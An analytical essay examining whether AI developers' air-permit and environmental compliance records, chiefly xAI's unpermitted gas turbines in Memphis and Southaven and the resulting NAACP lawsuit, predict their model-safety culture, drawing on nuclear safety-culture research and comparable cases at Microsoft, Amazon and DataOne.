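# Do AI developers' infrastructure compliance records predict their safety culture?

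## What would it mean for a permit record to predict safety culture?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI train and run large models in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of processors. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city, and grids have struggled to keep up, so some developers and their builders have installed gas-fired turbines on site. Residents, campaign groups and regulators have disputed whether these turbines had the air permits they needed. A company's compliance record is the history of its violations, settlements, permit disputes and responses to regulators, as documented in sources such as permit applications, inspection reports and court filings.

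Some observers use this record to judge a different part of the business, model safety, which is a developer's work to test, limit and monitor the harm its AI models could do. They reason that a company that will not wait for a permit will not wait for a safety test either.

*xAI Brings the "Move Fast and Break Things" Mindset to Memphis* (2025), an article from the advocacy group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, attributes the dangers of both xAI's turbines and AI to one mindset. After hearing south Memphis residents speak against a permit for the turbines, the writer saw in the pace of construction "a culture that prizes speed over reflection, dominance over deliberation", and connected it to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI that slips out of human control. Joshi, in *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all*, reasons similarly about Anthropic,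 which agreed in May 2026 to rent computing power at Colossus, xAI's Memphis data centre. Joshi took the deal as confirmation of the company's character, writing that "Anthropic do not care. They never cared." The remark is about climate and air pollution, and Joshi does not extend it to model safety. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called the same contract "a really bad look", which criticises Anthropic's judgement more than its character.

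Inferring safety culture from permit records appeals to outsiders because they can observe a developer's infrastructure more easily than its internal decisions. Resilience's *Data centers have exposed big tech’s trust deficit* (2026) describes AI as hard to see even for people who use it daily, whereas a data centre can be "seen, measured, and voted on". Environmental lawyers have counted xAI's turbines from an aeroplane, but outsiders usually cannot see whether a manager has overruled a safety team. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, Fortune (2025) asked whether a report existed and got no reply, so readers could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or withheld the results.

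The visibility of permits is a reason to look at them, but it doesn't show that they are informative. Masley, who writes about AI's environmental footprint and also worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, argues that the public backlash is mostly about data centres themselves, and doubts that a person's views on the buildings reveal much about their views on AI risk. Yet Masley also said of Colossus, as quoted by Willison, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". A person can therefore disapprove of a developer's compliance record and still leave open what it implies about the developer's models.

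### Safety culture and its measurement

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 review of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and it spread before people agreed on its meaning. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known by its series number, INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Under INSAG-4, a plant's owner should declare that safety will override production schedules if necessary, and staff should avoid shortcuts. Beyond nuclear plants, safety culture means the shared priorities and habits that determine whether an organisation maintains safety when it conflicts with speed or profit.

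Attitudes are intangible, and the IAEA's advisers expected every operator who read their description to answer, "But this is what we do already". So they looked for tangible signs of those attitudes. An assessor can ask staff whether they follow procedures strictly when a quicker method is available, count significant events and overdue repairs, and check how thoroughly managers review a mishap and correct its causes. INSAG-4 also lists an open relationship between plant managers and the regulator, which supports the permit argument somewhat, since a compliance record documents such a relationship. But the regulator in INSAG-4 oversees the hazard in question, while a county air inspector has no authority over AI models.

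The standard methods of assessing safety culture all depend on access to the organisation. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups, involving staff at every level. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed 2,876 survey responses from 63 sites, which covered 97 per cent of US nuclear plants. They compared each site's average score with data that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry already collected on emergency reactor shutdowns, inspection findings, human errors and "allegations", which are safety concerns that workers or members of the public report to the regulator. They made the comparison for the time of the survey and again for the following year, and found statistically significant correlations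 with several of these indicators.

The links in this literature are real but modest. Morrow and colleagues summarise earlier pooled studies that found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture surveys and accident or injury rates. Squaring these correlations shows that culture scores account for roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the variation in those rates.

An organisation can score well on a safety culture survey of its own members and still have the weakness that later causes an accident. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, had surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron a few weeks before one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor. The survey, answered by 31 of the squadron's 76 members, rated it very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in its approach to breaking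 rules. The accident investigators named both as causes. Antonsen, in *Assessing Safety Culture*, compared a 2003 survey of the Norwegian offshore installation Snorre Alpha with a very serious incident there in 2004, and according to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues that survey mispredicted too. When Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen checked the survey scores of several offshore installations from before their major incidents, only one had scored below the industry average a year ahead. These researchers picked their cases because something had gone wrong, so the results cannot show how often surveys fail.

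Outsiders lack even these imperfect measures for AI developers. No agency stations inspectors at the companies and publishes findings for each site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. Researchers need a developer's consent to question its staff or read its incident logs. Otherwise, they must rely on what developers choose to publish, what employees tell reporters, and conduct that anyone can observe from outside the developers' sites.

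### Three claims in one

Whether such conduct can stand in for a survey depends on its predictive validity, the degree to which a measure taken now forecasts a separate outcome observed later. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher scores go on to earn better degrees. To test compliance records in the same way, a researcher would score the records of many developers, wait, and then compare how each developer handled model safety, such as whether it published the test results it had promised or delayed a release after a bad result. The researcher would have to use how developers handled model safety as the outcome because safety culture can't be observed directly.

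A permit record should be tested against evidence of safety culture that is separate from the record and comes later. Someone who already knows about a company's unpermitted turbines may rate its model safety lower for that reason, and the record will then appear to predict a rating it helped to produce. Anyone who searches a company's past after a scandal will probably find a violation, since most large industrial operations have some.

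The inference from turbines to models also packs three claims together, and each could fail while the other two hold.

One condition for a permit record to predict safety culture is that it reflects the developer's own choices. It may not if the developer rents its data centre from another company, as Anthropic does at Colossus, or leaves construction and permits to a contractor. The record also depends on outside scrutiny, so a company with an active local inspector, or with neighbours who commission aerial surveys, will have more recorded violations than an equally careless company elsewhere.

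For a permit record to predict safety culture, the choices behind it must also carry over between departments. The people who order turbines and negotiate with a county health department are rarely the people who test a model for dangerous abilities. The two groups have different training and managers, and they answer to different outsiders. Carry-over would be more likely if the chief executive personally set the pace for both.

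Finally, a permit record can predict safety culture only if habits formed around ordinary risks extend to rare and severe ones. Turbine exhaust is continuous, local and measurable, and engineers know roughly what it does to lungs. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI models have not happened, so a developer gets little feedback on whether its precautions are adequate. A company might be casual about exhaust and strict about catastrophic risks because it takes only the latter seriously. It might equally be laxer about catastrophic risks because it gets less feedback there.

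Such a chain weakens quickly. Let *a* be the correlation between the record and the developer's attitude to rules at its sites, *b* the correlation between that attitude and the attitude of its model teams, and *c* the correlation between how those teams treat everyday risks and how they treat severe ones. If each link depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the record and the treatment of severe risks is *a* × *b* × *c*. With a generous 0.7 at every step, the product is 0.34, which means the two share about 12 per cent of their variation. With 0.5 at every step, it is 0.125, and they share less than 2 per cent. These inputs are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that the record can be a weak predictor even when each step is plausible.

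### Air permits in brief

Understanding a developer's permit record requires some knowledge of US air law, which comes mostly from the Clean Air Act. The Act classifies "stationary sources" of pollution by how much they could emit in a year. This is normally calculated as if the source ran at full capacity around the clock, unless an enforceable limit forbids that. In areas that meet national air quality standards, a new facility is a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it belongs to one of 28 listed industries, which include large fossil-fuel plants that generate power from steam. In areas that fail the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or lower.

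A company must get a major-source permit before it starts building a major source. The permitting authority notifies the public, takes comments and requires the best available control technology, meaning the deepest cut in emissions that the authority judges achievable for such a plant after weighing cost and energy use. The Act gives the authority up to a year to decide once it has a complete application. Facilities below the threshold are minor sources. They commonly need a state permit, but the review is lighter and quicker, and some states let small sources start up with little more than a registration.

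Much therefore depends on what counts as one source. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that is suing xAI, estimated that 33 turbines at the company's site in Southaven, Mississippi, could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. That averages about 76 tons per turbine, well under the 250-ton threshold, but the total is ten times the threshold.

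States write plans for meeting the national standards, issue the permits and carry out most inspections, though in some places, including Memphis, a county health department does this work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the national standards, approves the state plans and can bring its own enforcement cases. If neither acts, private parties can sue the alleged violator in federal court under the Clean Air Act, generally after 60 days' notice. The NAACP sent its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) on 13 February, and the lawsuit followed in April. According to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, the plaintiffs want a declaration that xAI broke the law, an order to install the best available controls, and a fine for every day of violation. Such a lawsuit enters a company's record long before a judge decides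 whether the company did anything wrong.

### The price of waiting

A data centre earns nothing until it has power, and a utility may need years to build the lines and substations that a large one requires. Scientific American cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt site that waits two years for a grid connection would forgo $20 billion to $24 billion in revenue.

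Portable gas turbines arrive on trailers, and companies can install them quickly. They don't use their exhaust heat, and plants that do are about 1.5 times as efficient, but the extra fuel costs little compared with a delay. The fine for a single violation is also small by comparison. Courts can impose a little over $120,000 per violation per day under the Clean Air Act, at the 2025 rate. One violation lasting a full year would cost about $45 million, roughly what four megawatts of AI computing would earn in that time. A large fleet could add up to many violations, and a court can also order a site to shut down, which would cost far more. Even so, the temptation to install turbines without waiting for a permit is strong enough to sway companies with ordinary priorities.

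### What a "poor record" can contain

A poor permit record can include at least four kinds of conduct, which critics tend to treat as one even though they differ a good deal in what they suggest about the people responsible.

If a pollution filter fails overnight and a turbine exceeds its limit until morning, the breach the operator reports may be due to poor maintenance or bad luck. The company's response reveals more about its safety culture than the breach itself. By INSAG-4's standard, an assessor would want to know how thoroughly the company investigated and whether it fixed the cause. Five failures of the same filter would be a worse sign than five unrelated faults.

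In a knowing breach, the company understands that a rule applies and breaks it anyway, perhaps after calculating that the fine would cost less than the delay. This comes closest to showing weak safety culture directly, because managers have put speed ahead of a safeguard they accept as binding. But a knowing breach is hard to establish from public documents, because proving knowledge usually takes internal emails, testimony or an admission, and companies often settle before any of these become public.

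A contested reading of the law is a different kind of case, and xAI's turbines are the best-known example. The company relied on the temporary-source exemption, a disputed reading of air rules under which trailer-mounted turbines may run for up to a year without a permit. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn: "temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year". Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that Mississippi's regulator agreed, which put it at odds with federal guidance. In January 2026 the EPA said that temporary turbines above the federal emissions thresholds may still need permits. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, told Scientific American: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." A company that adopts such a reading has shown that it is willing to act before the dispute is settled. How much this reveals about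 its safety culture depends on details that a count of violations leaves out, such as whether it asked the regulator beforehand and what it did after the EPA's statement.

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a site, legal category or corporate structure because lighter rules apply to it, and a developer can do this without breaking any rule. *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026) describes how Texas regulators let AI data centres start up thousands of new pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review. A developer that builds there under such a permit may emit as much as a rival in a stricter state and have no violations on its record, while the rival gets a violation for reporting one failed filter.

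## What did xAI do about permits for its gas turbines?

xAI went through the same sequence at two sites. It installed trailer-mounted gas turbines without air permits, ran them under the temporary-source exemption, and later obtained a permit for a different set of turbines at the same address. The first site was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. The second is a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers the Colossus 2 data centre about a mile away, across the state line. Most of the dated detail comes from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the document that opened its lawsuit. The NAACP is xAI's opponent, but it attached emails between xAI's side and the state regulator, along with aerial and satellite photographs, so a reader can check many of its dates and numbers.

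### Memphis, 2024 to 2025

An xAI subsidiary, CTC Property, leased the Memphis site in March 2024. By August, the site had sixteen turbines that could generate about 105 megawatts, and neither company had applied for an air permit. xAI kept adding turbines until the end of March 2025, when, according to the NAACP, it had 35 with a total capacity of 421 megawatts. xAI justified this with its consultant's 364-day argument.

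In January 2025 xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit covering 15 turbines. That spring Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running and the others were in storage. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which, with Earthjustice, represents the NAACP, then published thermal images showing 33 of the 35 giving off heat. It estimated that the turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, several times the threshold for a major source.

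In June 2025, the NAACP notified xAI that it might sue over the Memphis turbines. On 2 July, the county granted the permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. The permit caps their nitrogen oxide emissions at 87 tons a year, low enough to keep the site out of the major-source category. The county did not decide whether the earlier turbines had been legal.

### Southaven, from July 2025

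On 25 July Brent Mayo, xAI's vice-president of operations, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to generate power in Southaven and that, in its view, it was "allowed" to install and run the turbines without permits. The department replied on 29 July that the turbines were "exempt" as long as each one stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. The first three were on site by 1 August.

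In mid-August xAI's consultants told the department to expect 16 turbines. By 10 September the plan was for 18, with a capacity of about 400 megawatts, and on 11 December the consultants announced nine more, for a total of 27. An aerial photograph taken on 31 October shows 18 turbines, and a thermal image from the same day shows at least nine of them running. Photographs taken between January and April 2026 show 27.

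xAI kept running its turbines after the EPA's statement of January 2026, which came with revised emission standards and treated temporary units as stationary sources. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, drone footage shows them operating nearly two weeks after the EPA's announcement.

xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the Southaven site, had by then applied for a permit for a permanent plant there, though only after construction of the temporary one had begun. Mississippi granted it in March 2026. The permit allows 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 megawatts and limits their nitrogen oxides to about 423 tons a year. None of the trailer-mounted turbines fall under it, because the permanent plant uses other makes and models. By the NAACP's estimate the 27 temporary turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year from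 495 megawatts. Per megawatt, that is nearly ten times what the permitted plant may emit, which gives some idea of how much a permit review can change.

The NAACP sent its notice about Southaven in February and sued on 14 April. On 6 May it asked the court for an emergency order, alleging that xAI had added six turbines to the original 27 by the day of the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The NAACP argued that the six alone would have needed a permit. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put the total at 57 in June. The plaintiffs alleged at least 59 that same month, as reported in E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, and Reuters also counted 59 in July. By October the total was 69, according to Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration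 request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The plaintiffs' emissions estimate also rose, to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), published on 20 October.

| Date | Site | Turbines | Source of the count | Potential nitrogen oxides, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | NAACP | "hundreds" |
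| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | NAACP | 1,200 to 2,000 (Southern Environmental Law Center) |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | Aerial photograph and xAI's consultants | no estimate |
| January to early April 2026 | Southaven | 27 | Photographs and xAI's consultants | about 1,700 (NAACP) |
| 14 April 2026 | Southaven | 33 | NAACP, via Bloomberg Law | 2,508 (NAACP) |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 | Route Fifty | no estimate |
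| June and July 2026 | Southaven | 59 | Plaintiffs, via E&E News; Reuters | no estimate |
| October 2026 | Southaven | 69 | Lin | over 5,000 (Earthjustice) |

The estimates for Southaven differ mostly because the fleet grew. They work out at about 63 tons per turbine for 27 turbines, 76 for 33 and, if the October figure covers all 69, a little over 72. The plaintiffs or their lawyers produced all these estimates of potential emissions. Actual emissions may be well below them, since the October 2025 image shows only about half of the turbines running.

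### What makes a turbine "mobile" or "temporary"

Mississippi's plan for meeting the national air standards requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source, large or small. The plan has fifteen exclusions, including ones for recreational heaters and equipment that prepares food for sale. One covers mobile sources, but according to the NAACP, none covers a source merely because it is temporary. xAI therefore needed its turbines to count as mobile to be exempt from the permit requirement.

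The twelve-month condition resembles one in the federal rules for "nonroad engines", a class that includes portable diesel generators. A portable engine can belong to this class, and so avoid the permits that stationary sources need, if it stays in one place for no more than twelve months. However, the Clean Air Act excludes any engine that is subject to the EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover combustion turbines that burn fuel at a rate of about 3 megawatts or more, as all 27 turbines in the complaint do. They also define a stationary turbine as one that does not propel itself, and add that it "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability". On this reading, a turbine does not become a nonroad engine by sitting on a trailer or leaving within twelve months. The definition was in force long before the EPA's announcement of January 2026, so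 xAI's lawyers could have found it before the first turbine arrived.

The plaintiffs also argue that the plant does not look temporary. xAI laid concrete pads for the turbines, which cost more and last longer than gravel or timber mats, and installed gas lines, two buildings and at least ten transformers. Some of the exhaust stacks are as tall as a three-storey building. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs say each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long.

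xAI's answer was that it had relied on the state's letter. The NAACP replied that the state had no power to grant such an exemption. Once the EPA approves a state's plan, the plan becomes enforceable as federal law, and a state official cannot waive it by letter.

The state exempted the temporary turbines partly because they would leave within a year. The first ones reached twelve months in August 2026, but the permanent turbines were late, and Lin reports that the department let xAI run some of the temporary units for another five months. Those units may therefore stay for up to seventeen months. The department maintains that they comply with state rules.

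### The federal government's attempt to end the case

On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed with prejudice, which would stop the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. The Defense Department's chief AI officer and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supported the request. Reeves cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

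The Justice Department cited national security. It also argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch authority over the enforcement of federal law, so a private group cannot continue a case that the government thinks should stop. This second argument does not depend on the turbines being exempt from permits. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, described it as an assertion of new authority and warned that the same reasoning could be applied to other environmental statutes.

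ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* reports that in June the EPA referred questions to the Justice Department and said it was not a party. By 8 July, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin had joined the department's motion to dismiss the lawsuit, correcting an apparent mistake in the original filing, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). The agency supported dismissal even though it had treated such turbines as stationary sources in January.

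The government appealed in September without waiting for a ruling from the district judge, Debra Brown, whose silence it treated as a refusal. In a brief of 12 October supporting a pause in the case, xAI told the appeals court that the US military relied on its Grok model for targeting in an ongoing conflict (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026). The appeals court refused the pause.

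### The rulings of 19 and 30 October

In her 19 October ruling on the government's request, Judge Brown let the EPA's administrator join the case but held that the Clean Air Act gives the government no power to end a citizen suit on its own. She wrote, as quoted by Lin, that the EPA's role as a primary enforcer "does not mean that the federal government retains complete control". She also found the September appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

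On 23 October, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case, asking the judge to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

On 30 October Judge Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss for three reasons, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes from CNBC: the NAACP has standing to sue under the Act, the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, and citizen suits do not violate the Constitution. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position on permits (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026), but held that the state's position did not bind the court.

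The second reason removes the main support for the temporary-source exemption in Mississippi, at least in this court. It does not make xAI liable, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove its facts, including how much the turbines could emit, and a higher court may read the law differently. If xAI loses, the state's letter could still affect the penalty, because the Clean Air Act requires judges to consider a violator's good-faith efforts to comply. They must also consider its compliance history, so xAI's record in Memphis may affect the penalty too.

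As of late November, Earthjustice's page for the case listed no later ruling. The May request for an emergency order to stop the turbines was apparently still undecided, as was the government's new claim. There was no sign of a new appeal.

### What the conduct shows

These choices were xAI's own, not those of a landlord or contractor. xAI wholly owns the two subsidiaries, and Mayo, who wrote to Mississippi as an xAI vice-president, was also an authorised signatory for MZX Tech.

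The regulator's consent is the best evidence in xAI's favour. The company obtained it in writing before the first turbine arrived, and its consultants reported each new batch to the state. Their figures match the photographs. A company trying to hide a breach is unlikely to have kept its regulator so well informed. xAI also fitted pollution controls that no permit required. Fourteen of the first 27 turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, and the others had water injection, a weaker control.

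Yet the consent carries less weight than an independent opinion would. The department answered within four days, the company had already stated its view of the law, and the state's governor later called the project a vital interest. The NAACP quotes emails about the permanent plant's permit in which officials mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized". The consent also came too late to explain what happened in Memphis, where xAI had already been running turbines for about a year.

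Federal support explains even less about xAI's decisions, because it came in June 2026, when 57 turbines were already in place, and it concerned who may sue. A count of enforcement actions would miss this case because a federal agency that backs the defendant will not fine it.

The repetition in Southaven rules out an oversight. At a public meeting that NAACP members attended, Mayo said xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. Mayo may have meant only the data centre's design, though the NAACP took the remark to include the turbines. Either way, xAI knew by July 2025 that lawyers disputed the exemption, because it had received a notice about it in June. A milder explanation for the repetition is that the approach had worked. xAI ended up with a permit in Memphis, and if it believed its reading of the law, it would have had little reason to change course.

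The turbines added after the February notice are stronger evidence against the company. It had 27 then and 69 in October, so it installed more than half of the fleet after the EPA's statement in January and after the NAACP had formally set out why it considered the plant illegal. xAI could have stopped adding turbines without shutting down the ones it had. Turning off the first 495 megawatts would have cost around $5 billion to $6 billion a year at the revenue rates that Cleanview estimates, and defendants who expect to win do not usually shut down while they wait. xAI could also have fitted stronger controls to every unit. According to the NAACP, controls of the standard that a major-source permit requires could cut nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent or more on the turbines that lacked them. For a judgement about safety culture, the failure to fit these controls may matter more than the missing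 permit, because the turbines were certainly polluting, even though the legal question was unsettled, and xAI could have reduced that pollution without conceding anything in court.

The gap between the number of turbines officials acknowledged and the number outsiders counted is weaker evidence of concealment by xAI than it first appears. In Memphis, the mayor acknowledged 15 turbines while outsiders counted 33, but it is unclear what xAI had told him. In Southaven, the company's reports to the regulator were accurate as far as the photographs can show. The public was in a worse position than the regulator because, without a permit process, nobody had to notify residents or take their comments.

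The two cases show that xAI will act on a favourable reading of the law, keep going when others challenge it, and expand before a court decides. They don't show how xAI responds to a clear prohibition, because no regulator or court had ordered it to stop. Its conduct since 30 October, when a judge rejected the "mobile" label, is a better test than anything it did before.

### The records of Musk's other companies

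If the pattern comes from Musk rather than xAI's operations staff, it should appear at other companies he runs. The correspondence the NAACP cites is from Mayo and the consultants, although the NAACP addressed its February notice to Musk as chief executive.

SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed xAI in February 2026, is the closest parallel. In 2024 the EPA fined it $148,378, and Texas's environmental regulator fined it $3,750, because the water system that drenches its south Texas launch pad was discharging without the required permit. SpaceX replied that it had asked both agencies whether it had to stop using the system, and that they had told it to continue. As in Southaven, the company began operating, cited a regulator's consent, and got the specific permit later.

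Tesla's record is longer but less like xAI's. It paid $275,000 in 2022 to settle EPA claims about emissions from painting at its factory in Fremont, California, and $1.5 million in 2024 to settle claims by 25 California counties about hazardous waste. The Bay Area's air regulator said in 2024 that it had issued 112 notices of violation over the Fremont paint shop since 2019. Many were for pollution controls that broke down or that staff bypassed, rather than for building without a permit.

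The Boring Company, which digs tunnels for Tesla cars under Las Vegas, signed an agreement with Nevada's environmental regulator in 2022 after earlier violations. In September 2025, ProPublica reported, the regulator accused the company of breaking that agreement nearly 800 times in two years, including by digging without approval and releasing untreated water onto streets. Of the alleged violations, 689 were missed inspections that an independent environmental manager should have done, so most of the total comes from a single failure to hire someone. The regulator could have sought more than $3 million in penalties but proposed $242,800. The company disputed the allegations.

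All three companies have environmental violations or allegations on record, and at SpaceX and the Boring Company some of these involve starting work before approval. This is consistent with a leader who sets the pace of work and tolerates the legal risk, but the evidence is thin because these figures have no comparison group. A fair test would compare Fremont with other car plants of its size and age, and the Las Vegas tunnels with other urban digging projects.

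## What do other developers' records show, and who is responsible for them?

xAI's permit record reflects its own decisions. Other AI developers get much of their computing from sites that someone else built and powers, so reading their records means asking how close the developer stood to the conduct, as well as how serious the conduct was.

### Microsoft and Amazon at their own sites

Microsoft trains its own AI models and also rents computing to others. In Leesburg, Virginia, it holds air permits in its own name. The state's Department of Environmental Quality sent one of them to the company's local data-centre director in March 2025 (Virginia DEQ, 2025).

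That July a substation serving a Leesburg site failed, and Microsoft ran 62 emergency diesel generators there for seven days. Perez (2026), in *Microsoft Ordered to Pay $2.5M for Leesburg Data Center Pollution*, reports that the site exceeded several of its permit's annual limits in the year to October 2025. It burned 1.19 million gallons of diesel against a limit of 655,850, and emitted 11.6 tons of volatile organic compounds against a limit of 6.86 and 102 tons of nitrogen oxides against a limit of 94.67. It therefore exceeded its fuel limit by 81 per cent but its nitrogen oxides limit by only 8 per cent.

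Microsoft told the state in October 2025 that the reported emissions came from a "worst-case calculation methodology" and that another method would be more accurate. According to environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich's summary of the state's order, figures from later tests at the exhaust stacks, submitted in mid-2026, still showed violations. Microsoft settled in September 2026 for about $2.5 million, agreeing not to contest the findings but not admitting the facts. CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* describes this as Virginia's largest civil penalty against a data centre. Of the total, $99,000 goes to a state emergency fund and the other $2.4 million pays for air-quality monitors.

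Microsoft had no choice about the outage, but it chose to keep the servers running through it. An operator that tracks its diesel use would probably have seen within days that the site was on course to exceed its annual limit. The alternative was to shut down part of the site and cut off customers, and many careful operators might have made the same decision. Microsoft's answer to the regulator is less reassuring. It said it was "confident that an event like this will not recur", based on the electricity provider's historical data. This is a forecast about the grid, but an assessor following INSAG-4 would want to know what Microsoft would do differently in the next outage.

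Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* reports that the same department considered letting data centres run backup generators during planned outages too, after a substation fire forced sites in the county onto diesel. Some generator use that would be a violation today may therefore become lawful.

Amazon's case in Virginia is smaller and closer to pure equipment failure. Amazon Data Services owns the Cosner Tech Campus in Spotsylvania County, which was still under construction when a power cut on 31 May 2025 started some of its diesel generators. The pollution controls should have started once the generators reached 572 degrees, but they failed part of the time, and the site exceeded its hourly limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the Fredericksburg Free Press' *DEQ issued air pollution violations on Spotsylvania data center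 campus in 2025* (2026), Amazon notified the state and filed the follow-up report that its permit required. In later tests, exhaust from two generators was slightly too dark, at 5.6 and 6.25 per cent opacity against a limit of 5. Both passed when retested in February 2026.

The state fined Amazon $72,067.80. Amazon replied that the fault affected three generator sets, that it had reported the problem "immediately", and that it had not yet taken over the equipment from the installers. The last point shifts some of the blame to a contractor, although Amazon held the permit. The episode is close to neutral evidence about Amazon's safety culture, and perhaps slightly favourable, because the company reported the fault and corrected it.

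### Vineland, New Jersey

Microsoft's connection to the conduct in Vineland is much less direct. DataOne is building and operating a data centre there that could draw up to 350 megawatts, more than double what the whole city uses. The site is to supply computing to Microsoft through Nebius, a Dutch AI infrastructure company that has a $17 billion deal with it.

On 22 September 2026 New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million for installing and running 62 gas generators without permits. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the state's environment commissioner called it "by far the largest" enforcement action against a data centre in New Jersey. State inspectors saw the generators on 29 July and said they had not been there in December 2025. But maintenance logs suggest that the first units started running in October 2025, according to Floodlight's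 *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*. Thermal footage from a data firm seems to show 25 running in late June 2026, and Floodlight used its own drone to find at least 45 running in August. The state was still deciding whether DataOne was in compliance when Floodlight published that footage, and issued the fine less than a month later.

DataOne almost certainly knew that gas engines need air permits, because it had applied for one for more than 30 larger engines at the same site. It withdrew that application in May 2026 after the state found several deficiencies. The company then chose fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, and ran the generators in the meantime. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight that DataOne needed "a final permit before bringing those generators onsite".

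Like xAI, DataOne defended its generators as temporary. A spokesperson said the company would apply for permits, though "we disagree with the temporary generator determination." Simon (2026), in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*, reports that the state gave DataOne 45 days to obtain the permits or stop, and let the generators run until then. But xAI had a letter from its regulator before the first Southaven turbine arrived, and nothing suggests that DataOne had any such assurance. New Jersey said it had issued no permits for generators at the site and had no application under review.

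The site has had other compliance problems besides the generators. In August the city of Vineland issued two stop-work orders, one because DataOne had moved the fuel cells, which will replace the generators, onto the site without permission. WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* quotes Zac Landicini, the founder of a local opposition group, who saw this as "a lack of respect for the Vineland approval process". Residents have also sued over noise, alleging that the county cited the site for it in March.

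Stevi Groetsch, who lives less than a mile away, asked Floodlight why anyone should expect a company that breaks one rule to follow the others. The question is fair when applied to DataOne's remaining obligations in Vineland, because the same managers are working on the same site to the same timetable. It is much harder to apply to Microsoft's AI models, because Microsoft did not install the generators and two contracts separate it from the company that did. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nebius did not respond.

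The fine itself was unlikely to change anyone's plans, since Cleanview estimates that AI data centres make that much revenue per megawatt in about five weeks. Buckheit suspected that DataOne was "breathing a sigh of relief" at being allowed to continue.

### Covington, Georgia

In Covington, about 40 miles east of Atlanta, Serverfarm and VoltaGrid started building a power plant before they had air permits for it. Serverfarm was developing a data centre, and VoltaGrid, a Houston power contractor, was to operate 33 gas engines to power it. The companies had applied for the permits in 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the unpermitted construction in July 2026, and the state issued notices of violation a day later. The state also ordered work to stop after its inspectors found the companies assembling generators.

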